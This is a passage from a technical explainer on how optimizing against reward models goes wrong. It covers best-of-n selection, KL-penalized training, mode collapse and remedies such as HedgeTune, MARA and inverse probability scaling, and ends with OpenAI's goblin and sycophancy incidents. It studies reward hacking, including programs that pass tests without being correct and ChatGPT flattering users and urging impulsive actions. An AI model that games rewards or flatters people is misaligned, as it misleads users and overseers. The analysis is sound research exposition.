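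Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may really be better, so the proxy learns to score them higher. With a large enough n, the winner is then an answer whose extra length doesn't improve it. The simplest form of the winner's curse can't explain the fall, because with normally distributed noise a fixed share of the winner's lead is real, so true quality would keep rising with n.

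The gold model defined the truth in this experiment. In real systems, human labels can also differ from what people want, for example when a labeler chooses an answer that only looks correct.

### Why rare, huge errors are worse

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning about heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not vanishingly rare, also applies to best-of-n. Suppose first that an answer's score is its worth plus an error, that both are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one answer scores 6. A worth of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as a worth of 0 with an error of 6, so in this case a very high score still points to a very good answer.

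If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, with a probability density that falls off as $1/x^3$ for an error of size x, a worth of 0 with an error of 6 becomes about 11 times as likely as a worth of 3 with an error of 3. This imbalance grows with the score. With an enormous n, the winner therefore has a very high score but is no better on average than a random answer.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for models that maximize reward minus a penalty on KL divergence. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some of these models can reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. When the errors are light-tailed, such as normally distributed errors, loosening the penalty can make the best model arbitrarily useful. Kwa et al. also searched for extreme scores from existing reward models and found the scores consistent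 with light tails. They caution that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as many real-world quantities are.

The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw can still happen when score errors have light tails. If the most overrated answers are also worse than average, best-of-n can end up choosing worse answers than random selection would, even when no single error is very large.

### Choosing n

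The obvious remedy is to stop before the fall begins. Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly, except that the 5% it scores highest are worthless. Let the true quality of an answer be its percentile, or zero if it is in that top 5%. Best-of-n then has an average quality of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

A single random answer averages 0.45. The average peaks at 0.62 with n = 4, then falls to 0.39 at n = 16. At n = 64 it is 0.04, because 64 answers nearly always include a worthless one.

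Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out when such a peak must occur. If true quality rises with the proxy score among low-scoring answers but falls with it among the highest-scoring ones, the average quality of the selected answers rises to a single peak as n grows, then declines. If true quality rises with the proxy score throughout, there is no decline. Average quality can also fall with every increase in n, or fall at first and recover later.

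As n grows, average quality changes direction at most once if true quality itself changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. They state that this holds for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too strong. Suppose answers are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The average quality of the chosen answers then climbs to 0.61 at n = 3, drops to 0.05 around n = 45 and is back up to 0.63 by n = 1,000. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't be sure it will keep falling.

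Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for finding the n at which average true quality stops rising. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. The true scores can come from a judge that takes more compute than the proxy, such as a larger model. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and uses them with the true scores to calculate n. The developer runs the larger judge only on this sample, then uses the proxy for every later question.

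One study tested tuning n on small reward models trained with labels from a larger one, much as Gao and colleagues had done. It scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and in some runs a quarter of the training labels were noisy. When true quality rose and then fell as n grew, a well-chosen n gave the highest quality. If selecting by the proxy lowers true quality at every n, it is best not to select at all.

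Another of their methods, best-of-Poisson, also draws the number of answers at random, so a developer can choose an average that isn't a whole number. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. Even so, in their tests true quality rose and then collapsed as the average number of answers grew.

### Drawing among the n answers

Soft best-of-n also generates n answers, but it samples one from a softmax over their scores. The lower the temperature, the closer this comes to ordinary best-of-n.

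Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores are percentiles between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-1/T}}.$$

As n grows, this limit approaches 1/T. At a temperature of 0.2, the KL divergence therefore stays below 5 no matter how many answers the system draws, but with ordinary best-of-n it can grow without limit.

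The following table compares average quality when the reward model ranks every answer correctly and when the 5% it scores highest are worthless.

| Rule | Correct ranking | Top 5% worthless |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Best of 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Best of 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Soft best of 64, temperature 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

With 64 answers, softening lowers quality by 0.18 if the reward model is right and raises it by 0.55 if the reward model is wrong about the highest-scoring answers. Hard selection therefore has the higher expected quality only if the developer is at least 75% sure that the reward model is right.

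But best-of-4 does at least as well as soft best-of-64 in both columns, with a sixteenth of the answers. The two rules move the model about equally far from its base distribution. Softening is more useful when something else fixes n, or when a developer wants to adjust the strength of selection more finely than whole-number values of n allow. Khalaf and colleagues report that with a reward model that was wrong only about its top 5%, tuned softening raised true quality by about 10% over hard selection, starting at around 50 answers. That comparison uses the same n for both rules, so it doesn't show that softening is better than drawing fewer answers.

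Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and had another language model judge the results. With the weak reward model, hard selection made the answers more harmful at large n, and softening the selection reduced the damage. But harmlessness stayed close to 0.5 on their scale under every selection rule with the weak model and rose above 0.8 with the strong one, so improving the reward model helped far more than softening the selection. Their theory gives hard selection the tighter guarantee when the proxy has no error.

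### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Softening reduces the influence of all high scores, whether or not they are reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike those the reward model is likely to score accurately. This is a form of pessimism, which means preferring an option with a reliable score to one whose higher score may be a mistake.

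Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, uses a second, smaller network. As the reward model processes an answer, it produces internal numbers that represent the text. The small network is trained to predict those numbers on typical answers from the language model. Its predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of text and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the small network requires no human labels, and the extra check takes about as much computation as the original scoring.

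They tested a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, and drew up to 512 answers per question. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
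| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and reached a higher peak. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty therefore protected against a bad reward model but didn't make its scores useful.

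One of their examples is a problem about the difference between two people's amounts of laundry. The language model wrote a long, orderly solution that arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. That answer also followed the required format, which the wrong laundry answer did not, so part of the improvement may come from formatting rather than reasoning. A penalty on unfamiliarity could also lower the rank of an answer that is unfamiliar because it is exceptionally good.

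### Is best-of-n a poor rule or an optimal one?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n is suboptimal, meaning that another rule can guarantee better answers from the same model and reward model. By contrast, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen.

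The results are compatible because they use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true quality of the chosen answer, and the reward model's error by the average squared gap between its scores and the true ones. This error can be small even if the model badly misjudges a few rare answers, and best-of-n with a large n finds the overrated ones. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much selection can raise the probability of any rare answer, and they prove that the quality of its answers doesn't degrade as n grows.

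Sriraman and Block study the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one. They measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong answer from a pair. They argue that this fits practice better, because reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true numerical quality. Rare answers of extreme quality can dominate an average but hardly affect a win rate.

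The choice between the two measures depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. If a chatbot suggests a dull birthday message, the harm is small, and the win rate is a sensible measure. If it gives dangerous medical advice, the win rate counts that as one loss, the same as the dull message. Average quality is the better measure in that case, and the warning from Huang and colleagues applies.

In both papers, n can be too large. In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the possible harm grows roughly as n times the reward model's error rate, because selection can make any answer up to n times as likely. A reward model that gets 1% of typical pairs wrong could get up to 16% wrong when the pairs include a best-of-16 winner. Sriraman and Block propose picking uniformly at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers instead, and they prove that this rule's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.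 The later section on quantilizers examines the rule.

Sriraman and Block note that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, best-of-n with the right n mostly did better than the more complicated method, or did as well with fewer answers. The more complicated method is safer for a developer who can't find the right n, which is likely whenever true quality is hard to measure.

### When a computer can check the answer

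Hard selection works best when the score is the goal itself. A proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, so the system can keep drawing answers until one passes. If a model proves a theorem in 5% of its attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. The same arithmetic made the invented references common, but here the rare answer is the one people want. Softer selection could only hurt, because it would sometimes return a failed proof instead of a valid one.

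Tests of computer programs are less complete. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct, another 1% pass the tests without being correct, and the rest fail. If the system picks at random among the programs that pass, it has a one in six chance of picking a wrong one, however many programs the model writes. A pass-or-fail score limits the damage because no wrong program can score higher than a correct one.

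The ceiling on accuracy depends on how hard the problem is. If only 0.1% of programs are correct and another 1% are wrong but still pass the tests, 91% of the programs that pass are wrong. Sampling more programs makes it almost certain that at least one will pass, but a program that passes is no more likely to work.

Wang and colleagues point out another limit. In mathematics, a lucky guess with made-up reasoning passes a check of the final answer as easily as a careful solution does. This does no harm if the user needs only the number. But if the user wants to learn from the explanation or reuse its steps on another problem, the check leaves out part of the goal, and the score is again a proxy.

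## Training on reward: how near-equal answers collapse into one

Reinforcement learning builds the preference for high scores into the language model, whereas best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and makes a new selection for every question. The model writes answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. After enough training, the model can give almost the same answer each time, even if it draws every word at random and other answers are just as good. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

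### Reward minus a penalty

A model that trains on reward alone can learn to exploit flaws in the reward, as *SAGE*, a paper on training reasoning models, warns. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving answer y, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, $R(y)$ is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

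Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which model does best. Start with the distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\ln\pi^* - \beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}} + \beta\ln Z$. If this replaces R in the first formula, the terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

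$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. This is a softmax over rewards, weighted by the base probabilities, with β as the temperature. For any two answers, the odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

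If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, these are the ordinary softmax odds. The table compares a gap of 0.01 with a gap of 1.

| β | Rewards 0.01 apart | Rewards 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 to 1 | about 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 0.001 | 22,000 to 1 | about 10⁴³⁴ to 1 |

Suppose wrong answers earn 0 and right answers earn about 1, with differences of 0.01 for style. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy already makes a wrong answer 22,000 times less likely than an equally common right one, and it barely favors one style over another. Lowering β to 0.001 barely improves correctness, but it nearly eliminates the slightly less favored style. A developer who cares about real differences of 0.01 would need the lower β and a reward they trust to that precision.

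### When the optimum itself is narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a collapsed model is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. One reason is a low β, and they describe 0.001 as a common choice.

The other reason applies when rewards are equal, for example when a checker gives 1 to every correct proof. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct proofs, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model at any β. If the reference model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another, perfect training leaves the odds at 99 to 1.

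"Collapse" is a strong word for this second case. If the two proofs start at 9.9% and 0.1% and the other 90% of answers are wrong, perfect training raises the proofs to 99% and 1%, so the rare proof becomes ten times as common. GX-Chen and colleagues count a model as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and by that standard the trained model is not varied.

When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β determines which answer the trained model favors. In one simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 was 6.7 times as common in the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.13, and the trained model switched from favoring the common answer to favoring the higher-reward one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

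Other researchers blame the form of the penalty. KL divergence changes when its two distributions are swapped, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes lost variety to the usual version, reverse KL, because it tends to favor a few high-probability answers. GX-Chen and colleagues worked out the optimum for the swapped version. For two equally common answers whose rewards differ by 0.01, with β = 0.001, their formula gives odds of about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. The higher-reward answer still gets 95% of the probability, and answers with equal rewards still keep their odds from the base model.

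### A small bonus for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the program picks the one with the highest base probability as the anchor, z, and gives each good answer y the reward

$$R(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

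The bonus exactly cancels the difference in base probability, so all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The optimum is so sensitive to small differences in reward that, for the two proofs with odds of 99 to 1 and β = 0.001, raising the rare proof's reward from 1 to 1.0046 is enough to make them equally likely.

MARA ignores any difference in quality above the threshold. It also raises the probability of a rare wrong answer that the checker wrongly accepts, because the optimum makes that answer as likely as the most common correct one. Unlike best-of-n, MARA sets no limit on how many times more likely an answer can become.

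The researchers first asked a small language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the reference model. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give each number about half the time.

On open-ended questions, MARA had mixed results against GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method that draws a group of answers to each question and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. A separate reward model gave MARA's answers a higher average score, 1.45 or 1.60 depending on the penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. MARA also produced more distinct ideas in ten answers, 4.14 or 4.62 compared with 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25. But it scored no higher than GRPO on a measure of how much the answers differed in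 meaning, with 0.186 or 0.193 compared with 0.193, and both methods scored below the untrained model's 0.220.

In a search for drug candidates, MARA found good molecules somewhat sooner than the standard method. On one task it needed 3,654 evaluations to find 100 molecules above the stricter quality threshold, compared with 4,114. Its molecules were no more varied in structure, and on one measure at the looser threshold they were less varied.

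The test with 1 and 2 also shows that the training process itself contributes to the collapse, beyond any effect of a narrow optimum. Both numbers earned the same reward, so perfect training would have kept the reference model's odds between them, but the trained models moved away from those odds.

### How a lead grows during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such push. They drop the penalty, treat each final answer as a single outcome and follow an idealized, noise-free training process. If outcome i has probability $p_i$ and its reward exceeds the current average by $a_i$, called its advantage, then

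$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j .$$

The model learns from answers it has drawn itself, so each answer's advantage is multiplied by the probability of that answer. If two answers have the same advantage, the one drawn twice as often gets twice as much reinforcement, just as a song with an early lead gets more chances to be clicked.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 50%. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so A's lead over B grows even though both get the same reward. Solving the equations for this example gives the following shares as training removes the wrong answer.

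| Probability of the wrong answer | A's share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

A common answer can pull further ahead of a better but rarer one for a while. Suppose an answer with a reward of 0.9 has a probability of 60%, an answer with a reward of 1 has 10%, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.64. Multiplying each answer's probability by the amount its reward exceeds that average gives 0.156 for the common answer and 0.036 for the better one. The better answer therefore falls behind at first, and in real training it might disappear from the samples before it could recover.

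### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for any method that maximizes expected reward, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every outcome earns exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratios between probabilities don't change, no matter how unequal those probabilities are. In the example above, the push weakens as the wrong answer becomes rarer. Each further tenfold reduction in errors takes about ten times as long as the one before, so A's share approaches 100% but never reaches it in a finite amount of training.

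Real training also has sampling noise, which can start a collapse from a perfect tie. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) simulated GRPO training from a starting point where all correct answers were equally likely. The model collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which. One answer turned up slightly more often in a batch, training reinforced it, and it then turned up more often still.

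The loss of variety becomes hard to reverse once an answer stops appearing in the samples. With 16 samples per question, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of the groups, and it tends to lose probability whenever the others gain. Lochab and colleagues point out that every mix of correct answers has the same expected reward, so the objective does not push the model to restore the lost ones.

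A KL penalty does pull the policy back toward its base odds. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL penalties as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. The penalty grows as A rises above its base odds, so the optimum keeps A and B at 60 to 40. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found that GRPO kept both of two equally rewarded groups of actions in a simulation at every β above zero. Self-distillation, in which the model learned from its own correct samples, collapsed onto one group at every β.

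A penalty can prevent collapse in theory, but it doesn't reliably do so in practice. The runs that collapsed to a single number all had a penalty. If β is small, the penalty pulls only weakly toward the reference model, and an answer can vanish from the samples before the penalty restores it.

An answer with odds of 22,000 to 1 against it still has a nonzero probability, but hardly any user would ever see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore goes too far in the other direction when it argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer keeps a nonzero probability.

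### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the extra reinforcement that common outcomes receive, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(r_i-r_j)-(p_i-p_j)\sum_k r_k .$$

The probabilities settle at $p_i=r_i/\sum_k r_k$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two headlines with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 would end up with probabilities of 51% and 49%.

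Such a reward-proportional policy works best when bad outcomes have a reward of exactly zero. If 10 outcomes have a reward of 1 and 990 have a reward of 0.1, the ten good ones together get only 9% of the probability. The result also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 1 to both headline rewards would move the split to 50.3% and 49.7% without changing the gap between them.

To apply the idea in GRPO, the researchers estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. If 12 of 16 answers are A and 2 are B, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for A and 8 for B. Setting a minimum for the estimated frequency limits how large the rewards can get.

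They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, few enough to list in full. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and measured what share of the valid solutions its samples included.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding causes from experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes from a top view | 32% | 90% |
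| Finding logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The size of the gain varied with the settings in a way that is hard to explain. On the causal puzzles, with the best minimum frequency, the share was 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64.

They also ran a drug search, in which the number of molecules above the stricter threshold rose from 418 to 1,580. In a harder version, the standard method found an average of one molecule above the looser threshold, and the new method found 1,478. That gap may partly reflect the setup, since the same standard method found more than 5,400 molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' similar task, which used a different protein and twice as many evaluations.

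Counting frequencies stops working when answers rarely repeat. If a model writes 16 different essays, each has a frequency of 1/16, so dividing by frequency multiplies every reward by 16. GRPO then rescales the rewards within the group, which cancels the multiplication. Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026), in *MIPS*, confirm that the original method gets worse as the number of possible outcomes grows. Their version uses a second model to estimate an outcome's probability from a single sample, and it stayed close to the reward-proportional target on much larger problems. They tested it on grids, molecules and evolutionary trees, but not on essays.

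Two of the three MIPS researchers also worked on the original method, and no independent replication of the HypoSpace results seems to have appeared yet. Other groups have adapted the idea. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies a version to prompts for image generators. *MS-TTRL* (2026), which trains models without answer keys, scales up rare answers only if its procedure has already classified them as correct. Scaling up doubtful answers would amplify rare checking errors, which is also a risk with MARA.

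### Other places where variety disappears

Dymetman offers another explanation for collapse among equally rewarded answers. In theory, lowering β toward zero removes the reference model's wrong answers and preserves the relative probabilities of its correct ones. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case training can only approximate it, and a low β favors the approximation that gives correct answers most often.

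In Dymetman's example, the ideal model would give three correct answers 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One candidate model keeps those proportions but is right only 93% of the time. A second is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.06, the second candidate has the higher objective because its 5-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its larger penalty.

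Variety can also disappear before any training on reward. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models that went through the same three kinds of training. A model trained to write out its reasoning lost much of its variety in the first stage, which taught it to imitate example answers. A model trained to follow instructions kept more variety through that stage and lost it in the next, which used human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models trained on examples are more varied than the text they should resemble, so this kind of training doesn't always reduce variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to random variation that builds up over long training and distorts the target.

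These explanations can be true together, but developers can partly tell them apart. Measuring the variety of answers after each training stage shows which stages reduced it. If a model trained with a KL penalty has much more lopsided odds than the formula predicts from its rewards and base probabilities, the training process caused the difference, and changing β may not be enough to fix it.

### When opinion splits 51 to 49

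*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that exactly matches this split scores the two answers ln(51/49) ≈ 0.04 apart. A language model that maximizes this reward without a penalty gives the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and it happens even though the reward model is accurate.

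With a KL penalty, the result depends on β. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimum is as follows.

| β | Share of the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.001 | more than 99.99% |

A β of 1 reproduces the split only because the reference model started at 50/50. If the reference model had given the majority's answer 80% of the time, the optimum would be about 81%, which mostly reflects that model's starting probabilities.

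Preference matching replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so training maximizes expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. The optimum no longer depends on the base model's probabilities. An answer with reward $R$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, a softmax at a temperature of 1. The two rewards differ by ln(51/49), so the model gives the two answers 51% and 49% of the time.

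For language models, Xiao and colleagues apply this rule only to answers that resemble natural language. Without that limit, the entropy bonus would also favor spreading probability over many meaningless strings. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the preferences implied by its reward model. Much of this divergence remained with preference matching, but it was lower than with standard training, at 1.57 instead of 2.23 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for one with 1.3 billion.

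Whether a model should match the split depends on why people disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which even trained labelers disagreed 23% and 37% of the time. Some of this disagreement is taste, and some is error. If a fifth of labelers prefer a wrong date for a battle, a model trained with preference matching would give that date a fifth of the time. And if someone asks what the public thinks about an issue on which opinion is split 51 to 49, the best answer is to report that split, which a model can do every time instead of picking a side at random.

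*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related approach, which trains a model on several possible reward functions instead of one. In a test with two conflicting preferences, a single answer satisfied the right preference about half the time, but several answers from the same model covered both.

### What lost variety costs

Mode collapse can leave accuracy on a single attempt unchanged while making further attempts useless. Suppose half the problems on a test can be solved only by algebra and the other half only by drawing a diagram. A model that picks between the two methods at random and a model that always uses algebra both solve 50% on the first attempt. Within 64 attempts, the first model solves nearly all the problems, but the second is still at 50% because best-of-n has only algebra attempts to choose from.

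Lochab and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in reasoning models, where training often raises accuracy on one attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. They propose penalizing the model when it gives correct answers unequal probabilities. This raised the success rate within 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on a mathematics competition test, while accuracy on one attempt stayed competitive.

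Accuracy on the first attempt can fall too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from two families with five common training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. With every method, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, and tests showed that the models had lost access to distinct ways of solving problems. Prompting for several solution methods during training, and keeping any one from dominating, prevented the drop in the main comparison. This result supports the link between losing solution methods and losing accuracy, though the case for that link rests partly on a theory with strong assumptions.

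For many questions, people want one answer. Someone who asks for a train time or the safe dose of a medicine needs the correct figure every time, and a company wants two customers with the same complaint to be told the same refund policy. Changing the content of these answers would be an error, and there is little benefit in varying the wording. Mode collapse does harm in such cases only if the model settles on a wrong answer.

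*Forty Shades of Blue* lists creative work, open-ended exploration and questions that call for several perspectives as the uses that collapse harms most. Even there, a single user may not notice the problem. Someone who asks for a bakery name needs only one good suggestion, and a collapsed model can supply it. The problem appears when thousands of people ask and all get the same name.

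## ChatGPT's goblins and flattery: small incentives in a live product

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on many reward signals at once, including correctness, safety, tone and users' approval. In 2025, the company had to explain publicly how its rewards had unintentionally led ChatGPT to flatter people, and in 2026, how they had led it to keep mentioning goblins. The goblin mentions did much less harm than the flattery, but OpenAI traced them to one reward.

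### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs of the goblin habit to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for "goblin", and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

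Mentions jumped again a few months later with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to be playful and not too serious. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average other response (66.7/2.5 = 26.7, compared with 33.3/97.5 = 0.34).

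The playful instructions explain part of this difference. But mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was adding to it. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

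OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins also appeared without them. During training, the rate of goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The same network produces the answers for every personality, so a habit that training reinforces in one personality can show up in the others.

The habit could also spread through data, in a feedback loop like the one that raised the share of "nurse" labels in the photo example. Developers fine-tune models on answers that models wrote earlier, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

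OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

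OpenAI therefore instructed Codex to avoid talking about goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the ban appears twice in the published instructions, with an exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. In one user's chat logs, GPT-5.5 seemed to write "goblin" where a person might write "thingy".

### What the goblin figures support

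The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature words went with a higher score. It doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, so a lead of 0.001 in each of those datasets would produce the same percentage as a lead of 1. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of datasets. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers ahead in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, creature answers would lead in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence that the reward favored creature words if the reward had been chosen for testing in advance, but weaker evidence if it was singled out because it stood out among many.

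OpenAI also writes that it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, which suggests that the reward gap was not small. The rise in mentions doesn't show how large the gap was. Probabilities respond exponentially to reward gaps, so a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common at the optimum when its reward is higher by about β, the strength of the KL penalty. That gap could be 0.001 or 0.1, depending on β, and OpenAI doesn't report the value of β.

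The audit also doesn't isolate the effect of the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful overall, and OpenAI built the reward to favor playfulness. A cleaner test would replace "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and score it again.

The evidence for amplification and transfer is better. The reward favored creature words, and mentions of creatures rose during training, including in answers the reward didn't apply to. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused data, which would require training a model with only one of them. So the episode shows that the effects of an unnoticed incentive can grow and spread, but not that a tiny gap in reward was enough to start them.

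### The flattering update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

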